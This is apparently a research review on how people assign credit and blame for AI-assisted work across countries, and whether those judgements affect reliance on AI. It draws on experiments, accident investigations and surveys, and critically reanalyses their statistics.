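Users can also keep the credit by hiding their use of AI. If nobody knows about the AI, correctly following its advice also earns 8 units, and the threshold returns to 50%. Users then cannot blame the AI for mistakes, but they may accept this if they expect far more successes than failures. Fear of losing credit could therefore reduce the AI use that an employer sees without reducing actual reliance.

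Hidden AI use would also make errors harder to catch. A manager who thinks an employee wrote a report alone will look for that employee's usual mistakes and may not check for invented references. Surveys that ask people whether they use AI would miss some of this use, because people with the most reason to hide it also have the most reason to deny it. To study how losing credit affects reliance, researchers would do better to record use directly and vary whether colleagues will learn of it.

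### Accidents with cars, aircraft and air defences

Accidents involve higher stakes than experiments. Investigators often reconstruct in detail what the operator and the machine did, but they rarely learn what blame the operator expected beforehand. Kahn and colleagues use accidents to study automation bias, and their cases also show how hard it is to link reliance to credit or blame.

In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes but requires the driver's attention, failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver, who had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, died in the crash. US regulators later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal ones. They also concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, and in December 2023 Tesla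 recalled two million vehicles to add alerts and controls.

The regulators thus found fault with both the drivers and the design, but this doesn't explain why drivers stopped paying attention. Kahn and colleagues note that Americans usually blame drivers for crashes, but that blame often falls on the software when the car is automated. Drivers may not have known whether to expect blame for themselves or the software. Expected blame is also unlikely to be the main explanation because these drivers were risking their lives, and being able to blame Tesla would have done little to offset that risk.

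Comfort with the system is a better explanation in at least one case. Shortly before the fatal crash, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, wrote in an email that he had missed motorway exits under Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls, and that he knew this was not a recommended use. The email is unusually good evidence of over-reliance because he wrote it before there was an accident to explain.

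Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. New software meant to prevent stalls contributed to both. Boeing had not explained the software well to pilots, and the US National Transportation Safety Board found that pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed. The crashes are poor examples of over-reliance, although Kahn and colleagues include them in a report on automation bias, because pilots can hardly place too much trust in software they barely know about. The investigation is better evidence that Boeing relied on pilots to correct failures for which it had not prepared them.

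Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots' responses put the aircraft into a stall. Avery, citing Elish, writes that both the public and the official report heavily blamed the pilots and largely treated the mechanical fault as an afterthought. Kahn and colleagues also fault the design for giving the crew too many warnings in quick succession, and mention concerns that routine automation had eroded pilots' skills.

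Each of these causes could be real, but the evidence from the flight is not enough to determine how much blame each deserves. The crew had no autopilot to follow by the time they made the fatal errors, so this was not over-reliance in the usual sense. If automation had weakened their skills, it had done so over years of safe flights. Counting how often pilots follow wrong advice would not detect that kind of dependence.

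Kahn and colleagues' comparison of two US air-defence systems comes closest to testing whether responsibility affects reliance. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS can each identify and attack incoming missiles and aircraft with little human input. The Army preferred to run Patriot automatically and trained its operators largely by rote. The Navy had several sailors identify each radar contact and made them responsible for doing so. Its training material also warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft could fail.

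The two services made opposite errors. In 2003, Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. In at least one of these incidents, Patriot could not fire without an operator's approval, and the operator made an error of commission by confirming the wrong target. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, which used AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner with nearly 300 people on board. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

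Making sailors responsible may have led them to rely on AEGIS less. But the Navy also differed from the Army in staffing, training and what it taught about the system's weaknesses, and any of these differences could have had the same effect.

The Vincennes crew had reasons to fire that had little to do with AEGIS. They were already fighting Iranian ships, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. If they had held fire against a real attack, they could have died, and a commander who survived would have had to explain the loss of the ship. Fear, expected blame and confusion would all have pushed the crew towards the same mistake, so their actions don't show how much each contributed.

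## How judgements of credit and blame differ between countries

People in different countries may give credit and blame differently. If observers in one country blame AI users more heavily, users there have more reason to avoid AI or hide that they used it. Researchers have compared countries in a handful of experiments, nearly all about imagined events, and have found similar patterns more often than different ones.

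### Credit and blame for an AI-written post

Between July and September 2023, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, gave 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore one version each of a story. In it, a character called Robin produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Robin either writes the post by hand with information from the internet, uses a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or uses a personalized model with extra training on Robin's earlier writing. The post turns out to be either useful to many people or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 (none) to 100 (all of it), but did not rate the AI.

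The experiment grew out of the credit–blame asymmetry, an idea that some of the same researchers proposed in 2023. People earn credit through effort, skill or creativity, and a user needs less of these when an AI does the writing. But people can be blamed just for being careless, and they can be as careless with an AI as without one. Using AI should therefore lower the credit for a good result more than the blame for a bad one. Personalization should restore some of the credit, because the model draws on Robin's earlier work.

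The table shows how Robin's average ratings changed, in points, compared with writing the post by hand.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalized model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Using the standard model significantly reduced Robin's credit in all three countries and did not significantly reduce blame in any of them, as the asymmetry predicts. The only significant changes in blame were two increases in the British sample. British participants therefore gave an AI user less credit for a helpful post and more blame for a harmful one.

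Singapore is missing from the table because of a programming error. The participants who should have read about a handwritten post saw information about language models before giving their ratings, so Earp and colleagues discarded their data. Comparing the two remaining groups still shows the effect of personalization. In Singapore, Robin got 17.6 more points of credit with the personalized model than with the standard one, which matches the US gain to one decimal place. The gain was 14.3 points in the UK but only 5.1 in China, where it was not significant. Chinese participants had taken away less credit for using the standard model, so there was less to restore, but personalization also restored a smaller share of it, about 43% compared with 71% in the US and 77% in the UK.

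Blame was higher than credit in every version of the story, including the one without AI, so AI cannot be the cause of that gap. The gap also may not mean much, because participants rated credit and blame on separate scales, and 10 points on one need not equal 10 points on the other. The comparison with the handwritten post is better evidence for the asymmetry. Some participants' reasons also fit it: a few explained low credit by Robin's lack of effort or creativity, while an American man wrote about the harmful post, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

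Earp and colleagues did not expect the British increase in blame and could not explain it. They suggest that some people may trace a harmful post from a personalized model to errors or biases in the user's past writing. This might explain why Chinese participants blamed Robin 5.3 points more with the personalized model than with the standard one. But it cannot explain why British participants blamed Robin more for using the standard model, which had not learned from Robin's writing.

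### How reliable the differences are

In the table, the result for blaming AI users is statistically significant in Britain but not in the United States. This does not establish that the difference between the two countries is significant. Earp and colleagues analysed each country separately and had not planned to compare them, so their comparisons are exploratory. Their published statistics allow a rough calculation of the gaps between countries, with 95% margins of error.

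| Effect of the standard model | Countries | Gap in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of credit | US minus China | 13 | ±10 |
| Loss of credit | UK minus China | 7 | ±10 |
| Loss of credit | US minus UK | 6 | ±12 |
| Rise in blame | UK minus China | 14 | ±7 |
| Rise in blame | UK minus US | 6 | ±8 |

By these figures, the Chinese sample differed from the American sample on credit and from the British sample on blame. The British and American samples may not have differed.

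Part of the difference between China and the other two countries may come from how people used the scale. The standard deviation of the credit ratings, a measure of how far they spread around the average, was about 20 points in China and 25 in the US and UK. Using the standard model lowered Robin's credit by 0.96 standard deviations in the US, 0.74 in the UK and 0.59 in China. The order of the countries is the same as when the drop is measured in points, but the drop in China is about three-fifths of the American one instead of about half.

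The samples also differed in ways that matching on age and gender could not remove. The researchers recruited through one online platform in the UK and US and another in China. They excluded 30% of the British participants, 28% of the Americans and 10% of the Chinese. Most of the British and American exclusions were for failing a check that participants had understood the instructions. The researchers also collected the data less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and people's ideas about how much work goes into using a language model may have changed since.

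### Robots in a mine and an AI in a bomber

Earp and colleagues asked only about the user. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021), participants in Japan and the United States judged either a repair robot or a human repairman. In the scenario, a runaway train is about to kill four miners, and the repairman or robot can save them by opening a chute, which will kill a fifth. Participants first said whether opening the chute would be morally permissible, then learned what the repairman or robot had decided and rated its blame on a slider.

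When the agent opened the chute, people blamed the robot and the repairman about equally (42 and 41 points). When the agent did nothing, they blamed the robot more than the repairman (24 and 14 points). This pattern did not differ significantly between the two countries. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted that it would be the same in both because, they argued, blame depends on judging causes and intentions, which people everywhere do in much the same way. They suggest that the robot was blamed more for doing nothing because people can imagine why a person would hesitate to kill someone and make allowances, but find this harder with a robot.

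Americans gave robots and repairmen an average of 37 points of blame, and Japanese participants gave them 27. But the groups also differed in other ways. The Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21 who took part for a course, while the Americans were online workers with an average age of 37. The researchers also excluded everyone who rejected the robot as a target for moral judgement, for example by writing that it was only a machine or that its designers were to blame. This removed 25% of the Americans who read about the robot and 19% of the Japanese. Many of them would presumably have given the robot little blame, so excluding them may have raised the American average for robots more than the Japanese one.

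Views on what the robot should do differed more between countries than the pattern of blame did. In Japan, 51% of participants thought it was permissible for the robot to open the chute, and 40% thought it was permissible for the repairman. The American figures were nearly equal, at 55% for the robot and 57% for the repairman.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany read about a war crime. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot, either a person or an autonomous AI, deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Participants in all three countries held the human pilot more responsible than the AI, by 0.62 standard deviations in the US, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They also held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a person, by 0.58, 0.70 and 0.73 standard deviations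 respectively. Participants therefore shifted some of the responsibility from the AI pilot to the general, and the average for the two together was about the same whether the pilot was a person or an AI.

The effect of an AI pilot did not differ significantly between countries. But only about 50 people in each country read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the German figure for the pilot is twice the American one. The researchers add that all three countries are rich, industrialized democracies, so similar results there do not show that people everywhere judge AI the same way.

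The two experiments had different results on whether people hold a machine or a person more responsible, but within each experiment the pattern was roughly the same in every country studied. The machine's actions seem to have affected people's judgements more than their country did.

### Automated cars in China and South Korea

Two sets of experiments compared China with South Korea. *Human and machine drivers* asked 1,657 people about imagined crashes modelled on the fatal Uber crash of 2018. The human was a supervisor, a backup driver or a passenger. The more the car drove itself, the less responsible participants held the human, partly because they thought the human had less control. The result held in both countries, for injuries of different severity, and whether participants rated responsibility or divided it up.

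Control is only part of the explanation, according to Zhai's *Not in Control, but Liable?*, which reports experiments with 2,668 people. Participants compared three people who could not steer or brake when the car they were in injured a pedestrian: the owner of a fully driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. Participants in both countries held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. They did not think these occupants had more control, but they did expect them to foresee the possible consequences of using a driverless car. As in the British reaction to Robin, the choice to use AI seems to count against the user. British participants might also have thought that Robin should have foreseen the AI's errors, but Earp and colleagues did not ask.

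China and South Korea are neighbours that share much cultural history, so agreement between them is weak evidence of how either compares with Europe or America. Comparing separate studies from different countries doesn't solve this problem. *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes experiments led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University in China. Participants assigned more blame when a car's automation caused a crash than when its human driver did. The Max Planck Institute's study, described earlier, found more blame for the human, but nationality may not be the reason, because that study concerned shared mistakes, while Liu's participants judged crashes that either the human or the machine had caused.

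The same problem arises with *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, which found that 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed government authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. British participants blamed Robin more when he used AI, but this contrast may reflect the different scenarios rather than the countries. Robin is a blogger, and an authority that follows an official system may look less careless than someone who publishes a post after a quick skim.

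### Explaining a defeat by an AI

People in different countries may also explain their own results differently. In *When people are defeated by artificial intelligence in a competition task* (Yokoi and Nakayachi, 2021), Japanese and American participants played simple logic games rigged so that they would lose. All of them played against a computer program, but some believed their opponent was a person. Afterwards they rated how much their own ability, their own effort, their opponent's ability and luck had contributed to the loss.

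Japanese participants put a loss down mostly to their own lack of ability, and Americans mostly to their opponent's skill, whether they thought the opponent was an AI or a person. The preference was slight in both countries, about a quarter of a standard deviation among Japanese adults and a fifth among Americans. Japanese adults also gave more weight to effort than to luck, while Americans did the reverse. The researchers had expected people to blame the opponent's ability more, and luck less, after losing to an AI, because people tend to expect near-perfect performance from machines, but this did not happen in either country.

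Participants then said whether they wanted to play the same opponent again.

| Players | After losing to an AI | After losing to a supposed person |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese students | 11 of 31 (35%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| Japanese adults | 69 of 202 (34%) | 46 of 109 (42%) |
| American adults | 39 of 73 (53%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |

The published table gives the last figure as 55.8%, but 23 out of 52 is 44.2%. The lower figure also fits the study's statistical model better. Only the Japanese adults were significantly less willing to play the AI again, and only in an analysis that allowed for how much they had enjoyed the game. Americans were more willing than Japanese adults to play the AI again, by 19 percentage points.

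That last gap is larger than its margin of error of about 13 points, but it comes from two separate experiments with very selective samples. Yokoi and Nakayachi removed everyone who failed an attention check, knew how to win, or realized that the game was rigged or that the supposed human opponent wasn't human. This left 311 of 788 Japanese adults and 125 of 500 Americans. People who notice that a game is rigged may well explain losing it differently from people who don't.

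How people explain a result also depends on the game. In a later study with games that depended partly on chance, Yokoi and Nakayachi found that losers blamed luck more than anyone's ability or effort, again whether they had played an AI or a person. Losers were also less willing to play again against an AI than against a person. They thought their chances of winning were about the same against either, so a lower expectation of success does not seem to explain their reluctance.

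Neither study shows whether people who blamed themselves were more or less willing to play again, because neither included the explanations in its models of replay. Playing an AI again is also not a form of reliance, since a person who wants a rematch with a chess program may not want to take its advice.

### Individualism, modesty and familiarity with machines

The longest-studied cultural explanation concerns self-serving bias. Yokoi and Nakayachi cite a review by Mezulis and colleagues (2004), which found the bias weaker in Asian samples than in Western ones. Japanese participants often showed the opposite tendency, blaming themselves for failures and crediting luck or circumstances for successes. One proposed reason is that modesty wins approval from others. The Japanese players' focus on their own ability fits this account, but they may have focused on it simply because they had lost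 a game of logic. Nobody in the experiments won, so the researchers could not check whether the same people would have been modest about winning. They also did not measure the desire for approval.

Weaker self-serving bias also cannot explain how Chinese participants judged Robin, since the post was not their own.

Differences in how people see themselves may also help explain why these judgements vary between countries. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an independent view, in which a person is separate from their surroundings and acts on them, from an interdependent view, in which a person is connected to other people and things and responds to them. In its surveys, Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI than European Americans did, and more important to feel connected to it. Someone with an interdependent view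 might see Robin and the language model as working together and so take less credit away from Robin, which would fit the smaller loss of credit in China. However, the surveys measured what people wanted from AI, not whom they would credit or blame.

The results from Singapore do not fit a simple contrast between East and West. Earp and colleagues chose it as their second Eastern country, but personalization restored as much credit there as in the US and over three times as much as in China. National averages can also hide differences within a country. In Ge and colleagues' surveys, African Americans' answers resembled those of European Americans in some respects and those of Chinese respondents in others.

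Familiarity with machines might also explain differences between countries, since people who have grown up with friendly robots, in films or at work, might find it more natural to hold one responsible. Japanese participants in the mine experiment trusted the robot more than Americans did (6.5 against 6.0 out of 10) and were more inclined to think that robots can feel (3.5 against 2.2) and can remember and control themselves (7.3 against 6.0). But none of these ratings explained why fewer Japanese participants rejected the robot as a target for moral judgement, or why they gave it more permission to act. Earp and colleagues measured experience with language models, interest in new technology and worry about AI replacing people in creative work. Controlling for all three did not change which countries gave Robin more credit for using a personalized model. The difference in blame between the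 two models among Chinese participants was no longer significant, but it had barely been significant before.

Religion may also matter. *Religion-Related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* relates such values to moral attitudes towards robots in the US and Japan, but these are general attitudes, not judgements of who caused a particular harm. The car studies found that perceived control and foresight helped explain why people blamed one occupant differently from another. These factors don't explain why countries differ, since the Chinese and Korean results were alike.

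None of these experiments linked a national difference in credit or blame to a cause it had measured. Researchers could do this by asking the people who judge Robin in each country how independent they consider themselves, or how much effort they think it takes to use a language model, and checking whether the gap between countries shrinks among people who give the same answers. They could also tell some participants that Robin spent a whole day refining the prompts. If that restored more credit in the US than in China, beliefs about effort would be a better explanation than individualism.

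## Whether national differences in attribution match differences in reliance

The four-country experiment on AI-written posts found some national differences in credit and blame, but its participants only read about someone using an AI. To learn whether such differences affect reliance, researchers need to measure attribution and reliance in the same people, in more than one country. A drone simulation from the University of Zurich comes closest to doing this.

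### A drone simulation in the OECD and India

In *Capable but Amoral* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022), 428 people recruited online played drone operators. Some had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory, while others had to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a football stadium. For each decision, they had 30 seconds to choose one of three locations. In the rescue story, for example, they could choose an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87, or a 48% chance of saving 92. Every participant made four decisions with an AI adviser and four with a human one. After each set, they rated from 1 to 7 how morally responsible they held themselves and the adviser. If the adviser was an AI, they also rated its programmer and seller.

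Participants held the human adviser much more responsible than the AI (4.39 against 2.64), with the programmer and the seller in between (3.69 and 3.81). They held themselves equally responsible whichever adviser they had. They did not rely on the AI less than on the human, although Tolmeijer and colleagues had predicted they would, partly because they would hold the AI less responsible. Participants departed from the AI's advice 52% of the time on the first decision and 38% on the fourth, compared with 50% and 43% for the human's advice.

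The researchers conclude that people relied slightly more on the AI in the last two decisions, but their significance tests are hard to reconcile with their percentages. A six-point difference on the second decision is far from significant (p = 0.454), yet a five-point difference on the fourth is highly significant (p < 0.001). The safer conclusion is that a large difference in responsibility went with little or no difference in reliance.

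*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023) used the same simulation to compare 302 people in India with 351 people in OECD countries, which are mostly rich. Nearly three-quarters of the OECD answers came from Europe and most of the rest from North America. The researchers changed the characters' names and appearance to suit each sample. These average responsibility ratings are sums of coefficients from the paper's regression tables.

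| Who participants rated | OECD | India | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves, with the AI adviser | 5.95 | 5.85 | −0.10 |
| The AI adviser | 2.60 | 4.49 | +1.89 |
| The human adviser | 4.30 | 5.10 | +0.80 |
| The AI's programmer | 3.56 | 4.87 | +1.31 |
| The AI's seller | 3.62 | 4.72 | +1.10 |

Indians held the AI far more responsible than OECD participants did. The article's text says that Indians held the AI and the human adviser equally responsible, but in the regression they rated the human 0.61 points higher. Indians also gave higher ratings than OECD participants to everyone except themselves, so part of the national difference may come from a habit of choosing high numbers. That habit would not easily explain why the national difference is 1.09 points larger for the AI than for the human adviser.

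Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people in a collectivist society like India spread responsibility over everyone who contributed to an outcome, perhaps including machines, whereas OECD participants mostly take it on themselves. The first half fits the table better than the second, because Indians held the AI more responsible but did not feel significantly less responsible themselves than OECD participants. Diffusion of responsibility therefore gives no reason to expect Indians to rely on the AI more. The simulation also gave participants little opportunity to shift responsibility, because the training in Tolmeijer and colleagues' version told them that they were ultimately responsible for the outcome.

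Both samples followed the AI's advice about as often as the human's. In regressions, the difference was one percentage point or less in each sample, with a margin of error of about four points. The regressions also allow a rough comparison of how often each sample departed from the AI's advice, assuming that half of each sample got each story.

| Decision | OECD | India |
|---|---|---|
| First | 52% | 44% |
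| Second | 52% | 50% |
| Third | 42% | 49% |
| Fourth | 39% | 45% |
| Average | 46% | 47% |

Average reliance was almost identical in the two samples, but it changed differently across decisions. Indian participants followed the AI more than OECD participants did on the first decision and less on the last two. An experiment with only the first decision could therefore have found the opposite national difference in reliance from one with only the last two. Agrawal and colleagues analysed the samples separately, so they did not test whether these differences were significant.

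### What the simulation could detect

The OECD and Indian samples differed in much more than nationality. The Indians were about ten years older on average (35 against 25), and only 24% were women, compared with 58% of the OECD sample. They were also much more likely to have studied mathematics (81% against 36%) and to have been to university (92% of the 222 whose education was reported, against about half). Adjusting for these and other characteristics reduced the difference in how much responsibility participants assigned to the AI only from 1.89 to 1.67 points. But no adjustment could separate the effect of country from that of recruitment platform, because Agrawal and colleagues recruited the OECD participants on Prolific and the Indians on Mechanical Turk.

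The simulation also had no clearly right answers. In the rescue example, choosing the first location gives the best chance of saving someone, while choosing the second saves the most people on average (0.51 × 87, or about 44, compared with 28 for the first). Either choice is reasonable. The advisers recommended the safest option half the time and the one with the best average result the other half, and never gave clearly bad advice. The experiment therefore cannot measure over-reliance.

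This measure may not capture reliance very well either. The researchers recorded only the final choice, so it has the same weakness as the agreement fraction described earlier. A participant who ignores the adviser and always picks the location with the best chance of saving someone will match the advice two times out of four, and so will one who always picks the best average result. Both would depart from 50% of the advice, close to the 46% and 47% in the table. The similar rates in the two samples might therefore mean that many people in both largely ignored both advisers.

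The capability ratings also suggest that the measure may not be sensitive to reliance. OECD participants thought the AI was more capable than the human adviser (5.66 against 5.14 out of 7), while Indian participants thought it slightly less capable (5.22 against 5.46). People usually follow an adviser more if they think it is better, so a sensitive measure should probably have shown this difference, but neither perceived capability nor responsibility had a visible effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a large difference in attribution can exist without an equally obvious difference in behaviour, but weak evidence that attribution has no effect. The comparison of how the two samples treated the AI relative to the human has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, so the simulation could have missed a modest effect.

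Each participant made four decisions with the AI's advice and then rated its responsibility, so a further analysis could look within the Indian and OECD samples separately and test whether participants who held the AI more responsible followed its advice more often. This would not prove causation, because the ratings came after the decisions, but differences in platform between the samples could not explain the result.

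### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured reliance in a task that did have right answers. In 2022, they surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples were representative, except that those from Russia and China covered only city residents.

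Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they gave a first answer, received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

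Participants changed 23% of the answers on which they received advice. They changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, they changed their answers more often if it was an AI than if it was a human.

The researchers were mainly interested in how reliance varied with people's background in AI, measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the least background switched 20% of the time when the adviser was an AI. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this by the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it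 too much, and experts know when to check it.

The fall at the top of the scale depends on very few people. The average score was 0.23 and the highest was 0.86, and only 25 of 9,016 participants got both knowledge questions fully right. Switching also includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants got 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so it made sense for many of them to defer to an adviser described as extensively tested. They could not have known that its recommendations were right only about half the time.

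Horowitz and Kahn surveyed people in nine countries but published little about how the countries differ. They adjusted for each country's average to study the effect of AI background among people in the same country, and they did not publish a separate switching rate for each country. They also did not ask who deserved credit or blame for a correct or mistaken identification, so separate rates could show whether reliance differs between countries but not whether attribution explains the difference.

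### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 members of the public from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers after advice 14% of the time, and the public did so 23% of the time.

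Cadets also made fewer errors of commission than members of the public. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers' model gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

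Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of rounds. This result is hard to interpret because the totals behind the percentages roughly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. The count of rejections therefore seems to include people who chose correctly, saw the AI agree and kept their answer, even though they had not rejected any advice.

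West Point training may have made the cadets better at judging when to trust an AI, as the researchers suggest, but comparing them with the public cannot isolate the effect of that training. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the public 52%, and people who can do a task themselves have less reason to take advice. The difference in errors remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill. The cadets also did the task three years after the public, and both AI and people's experience of it changed a great deal in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the aircraft task does not require knowledge of technology. It doesn't, but people's willingness to accept an AI's opinion about an aircraft could still have changed.

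Nationality is another possible explanation, since the cadets attended an American academy and the public came from nine countries. Comparing the cadets only with young American graduates and students would have removed most of this difference in nationality, but the comparison group would have been much smaller.

### National differences in trust and use

Surveys cover many more countries than experiments do, but most record what people say about AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that most studies of delegation measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use rather than observed reliance in decisions that matter.

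The broadest of these surveys is KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), conducted with the University of Melbourne. It covered 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, and found more favourable attitudes and more use in many emerging economies than in rich ones. Its trust scale includes a question about how willing people are to rely on information from an AI system, but the answers describe an attitude, not behaviour.

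In *Who lets AI take over*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) studied how willing 30,994 people in 35 countries were to hand socially important roles to AI. According to Neuroscience News, 45% of people across all the countries would trust an AI as their doctor, and three-quarters would use one as a companion and friend. A quarter of British adults would be happy to let it teach their children. Because these figures concern different roles, we can't tell from them whether the British are more or less willing to delegate than people elsewhere.

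In a survey by the consultancy EY (2026), 16% of people worldwide said that in the past six months they had used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention, and 10% had let it buy products for them. Two groups of markets were 11% and 13% behind the group EY calls "Pioneer" markets in this kind of use, and 12% and 15% behind in AI use of any kind. Because these gaps are similar, the difference may reflect how many people use AI at all more than how closely users supervise it.

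Usage records don't depend on what people remember or admit. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found in its third Economic Index report that richer countries used Claude more. People in lower-use countries more often had Claude automate work, while people in higher-use countries more often worked on tasks with it. According to the full report, India used Claude 0.27 times as much as would be expected from its population.

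Indians in the drone simulation held the AI more responsible, and people in countries that use Claude relatively little, as India does, more often leave whole tasks to it. The usage records can't show whether these findings are connected, because they contain no judgements of responsibility. Indian users may also do different work. Over half of Claude's use in India was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide, and a programmer can hand over a whole coding task and then test the result.

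The balance between automation and collaboration can also change quickly. Anthropic (2026) reports that the share of automated conversations on Claude.ai fell four percentage points between its previous report and November 2025, to 45%, while the share of collaborative ones rose five points, to 52%. The company suggests new product features may have contributed. A researcher who compared one country's attitudes in 2023 with another's usage in late 2025 could easily mistake such a change for a national difference.

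### Why country averages can mislead

Even if researchers found that people rely on AI more in countries where people hold it more responsible, this would not show that individuals who hold AI more responsible rely on it more. In an invented example, nine people in three countries rate an AI's responsibility from 1 to 7 and then receive ten pieces of advice from it.

| Country | Responsibility ratings | Pieces of advice followed | Average rating | Average followed |
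|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 6, 5, 4 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5, 6, 7 | 8, 7, 6 | 6 | 7 |

The country averages for responsibility and advice followed rise together perfectly (r = 1). Within each country, though, every extra point of responsibility a person assigns to the AI goes with one less piece of advice followed (r = −1). Putting all nine people into one analysis would not solve the problem, because their combined correlation is positive (r = 0.6) while the correlation within every country is negative.

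This could happen if country C had better AI systems, so everyone there followed them more, and also had laws that held AI companies liable, so everyone there was used to thinking of AI as responsible. Within C, people who had seen the AI make mistakes might blame it more and follow it less. A government that looked only at national averages might try to reduce over-reliance by persuading people that AI is not responsible for its errors. If blaming AI makes people follow it less, the campaign would make them follow it more.

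Two countries with the same average background in AI can also differ in how that background is distributed. Suppose everyone in one country has a moderate background, while the other is split evenly between people with the least possible background and people with the most. By the figures from Horowitz and Kahn's curve, people would switch 25% of the time in the first country and 18% in the second, the average of the 20% and 16% at the two extremes. Someone who knew only the countries' average backgrounds might attribute the seven-point difference to culture.

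Researchers who use the KPMG survey already face this problem. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared the survey's 47 national averages with an index that scores each country's democracy from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries trusted AI less, by 0.18 points for each extra point on the index. Democracy alone accounted for 47% of the variation in trust between countries. After adjustment for age, gender, education, national income and knowledge of AI, the difference fell to 0.04 points per index point and was no longer statistically significant, but democracy still predicted lower acceptance of AI and lower ratings of its trustworthiness.

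Kiss and Rosa-García warn that their results are correlations and that 47 countries are too few to support many adjustments. The results also cannot show that people who value democracy trust AI less than their neighbours do. Replacing democracy with a national score for blaming AI would leave the same problems, and experiments on credit and blame have covered far fewer than 47 countries.

The strength or direction of a correlation across individuals can vary by country. PsyPost reports an example from the 35-country study of delegation. Across all the countries, how connected people felt to others did not reliably predict whether they would hand a role to AI, but it mattered more in some cultures, especially for roles that depend on relationships. The link between blame and reliance could vary too. In a country where a company usually pays for its software's mistakes, a user who blames the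 AI may expect protection and rely on it more. Where the user usually pays, blaming the AI may only reflect disappointment with it.

### Whether attitudes to blame cause the differences

None of these studies shows that national attitudes to credit and blame cause differences in how people use AI. Only Agrawal and colleagues measured both in more than one country, and they found no clear overall difference in reliance between countries.

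One experiment found national differences in both moral feelings and behaviour towards AI, although it measured cooperation rather than reliance. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan who played economic games for real money with 604 Americans from an earlier study. In one game, the first player could end the game, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player decide whether both got 70 points or the second player got 100 and the first got nothing. Some people played against a human and others against an AI.

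Americans cooperated less with the AI than with humans, while Japanese participants treated both alike. Americans also felt guilty about exploiting a human partner but not a machine, a distinction Japanese participants did not make. Guilt is a form of self-blame, so these results fit the idea that moral judgements affect how people treat AI. But guilt about harming a machine differs from blaming it for an error, and the AI here was an opponent with its own interests, not an aid working for the user. With only two countries compared, other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

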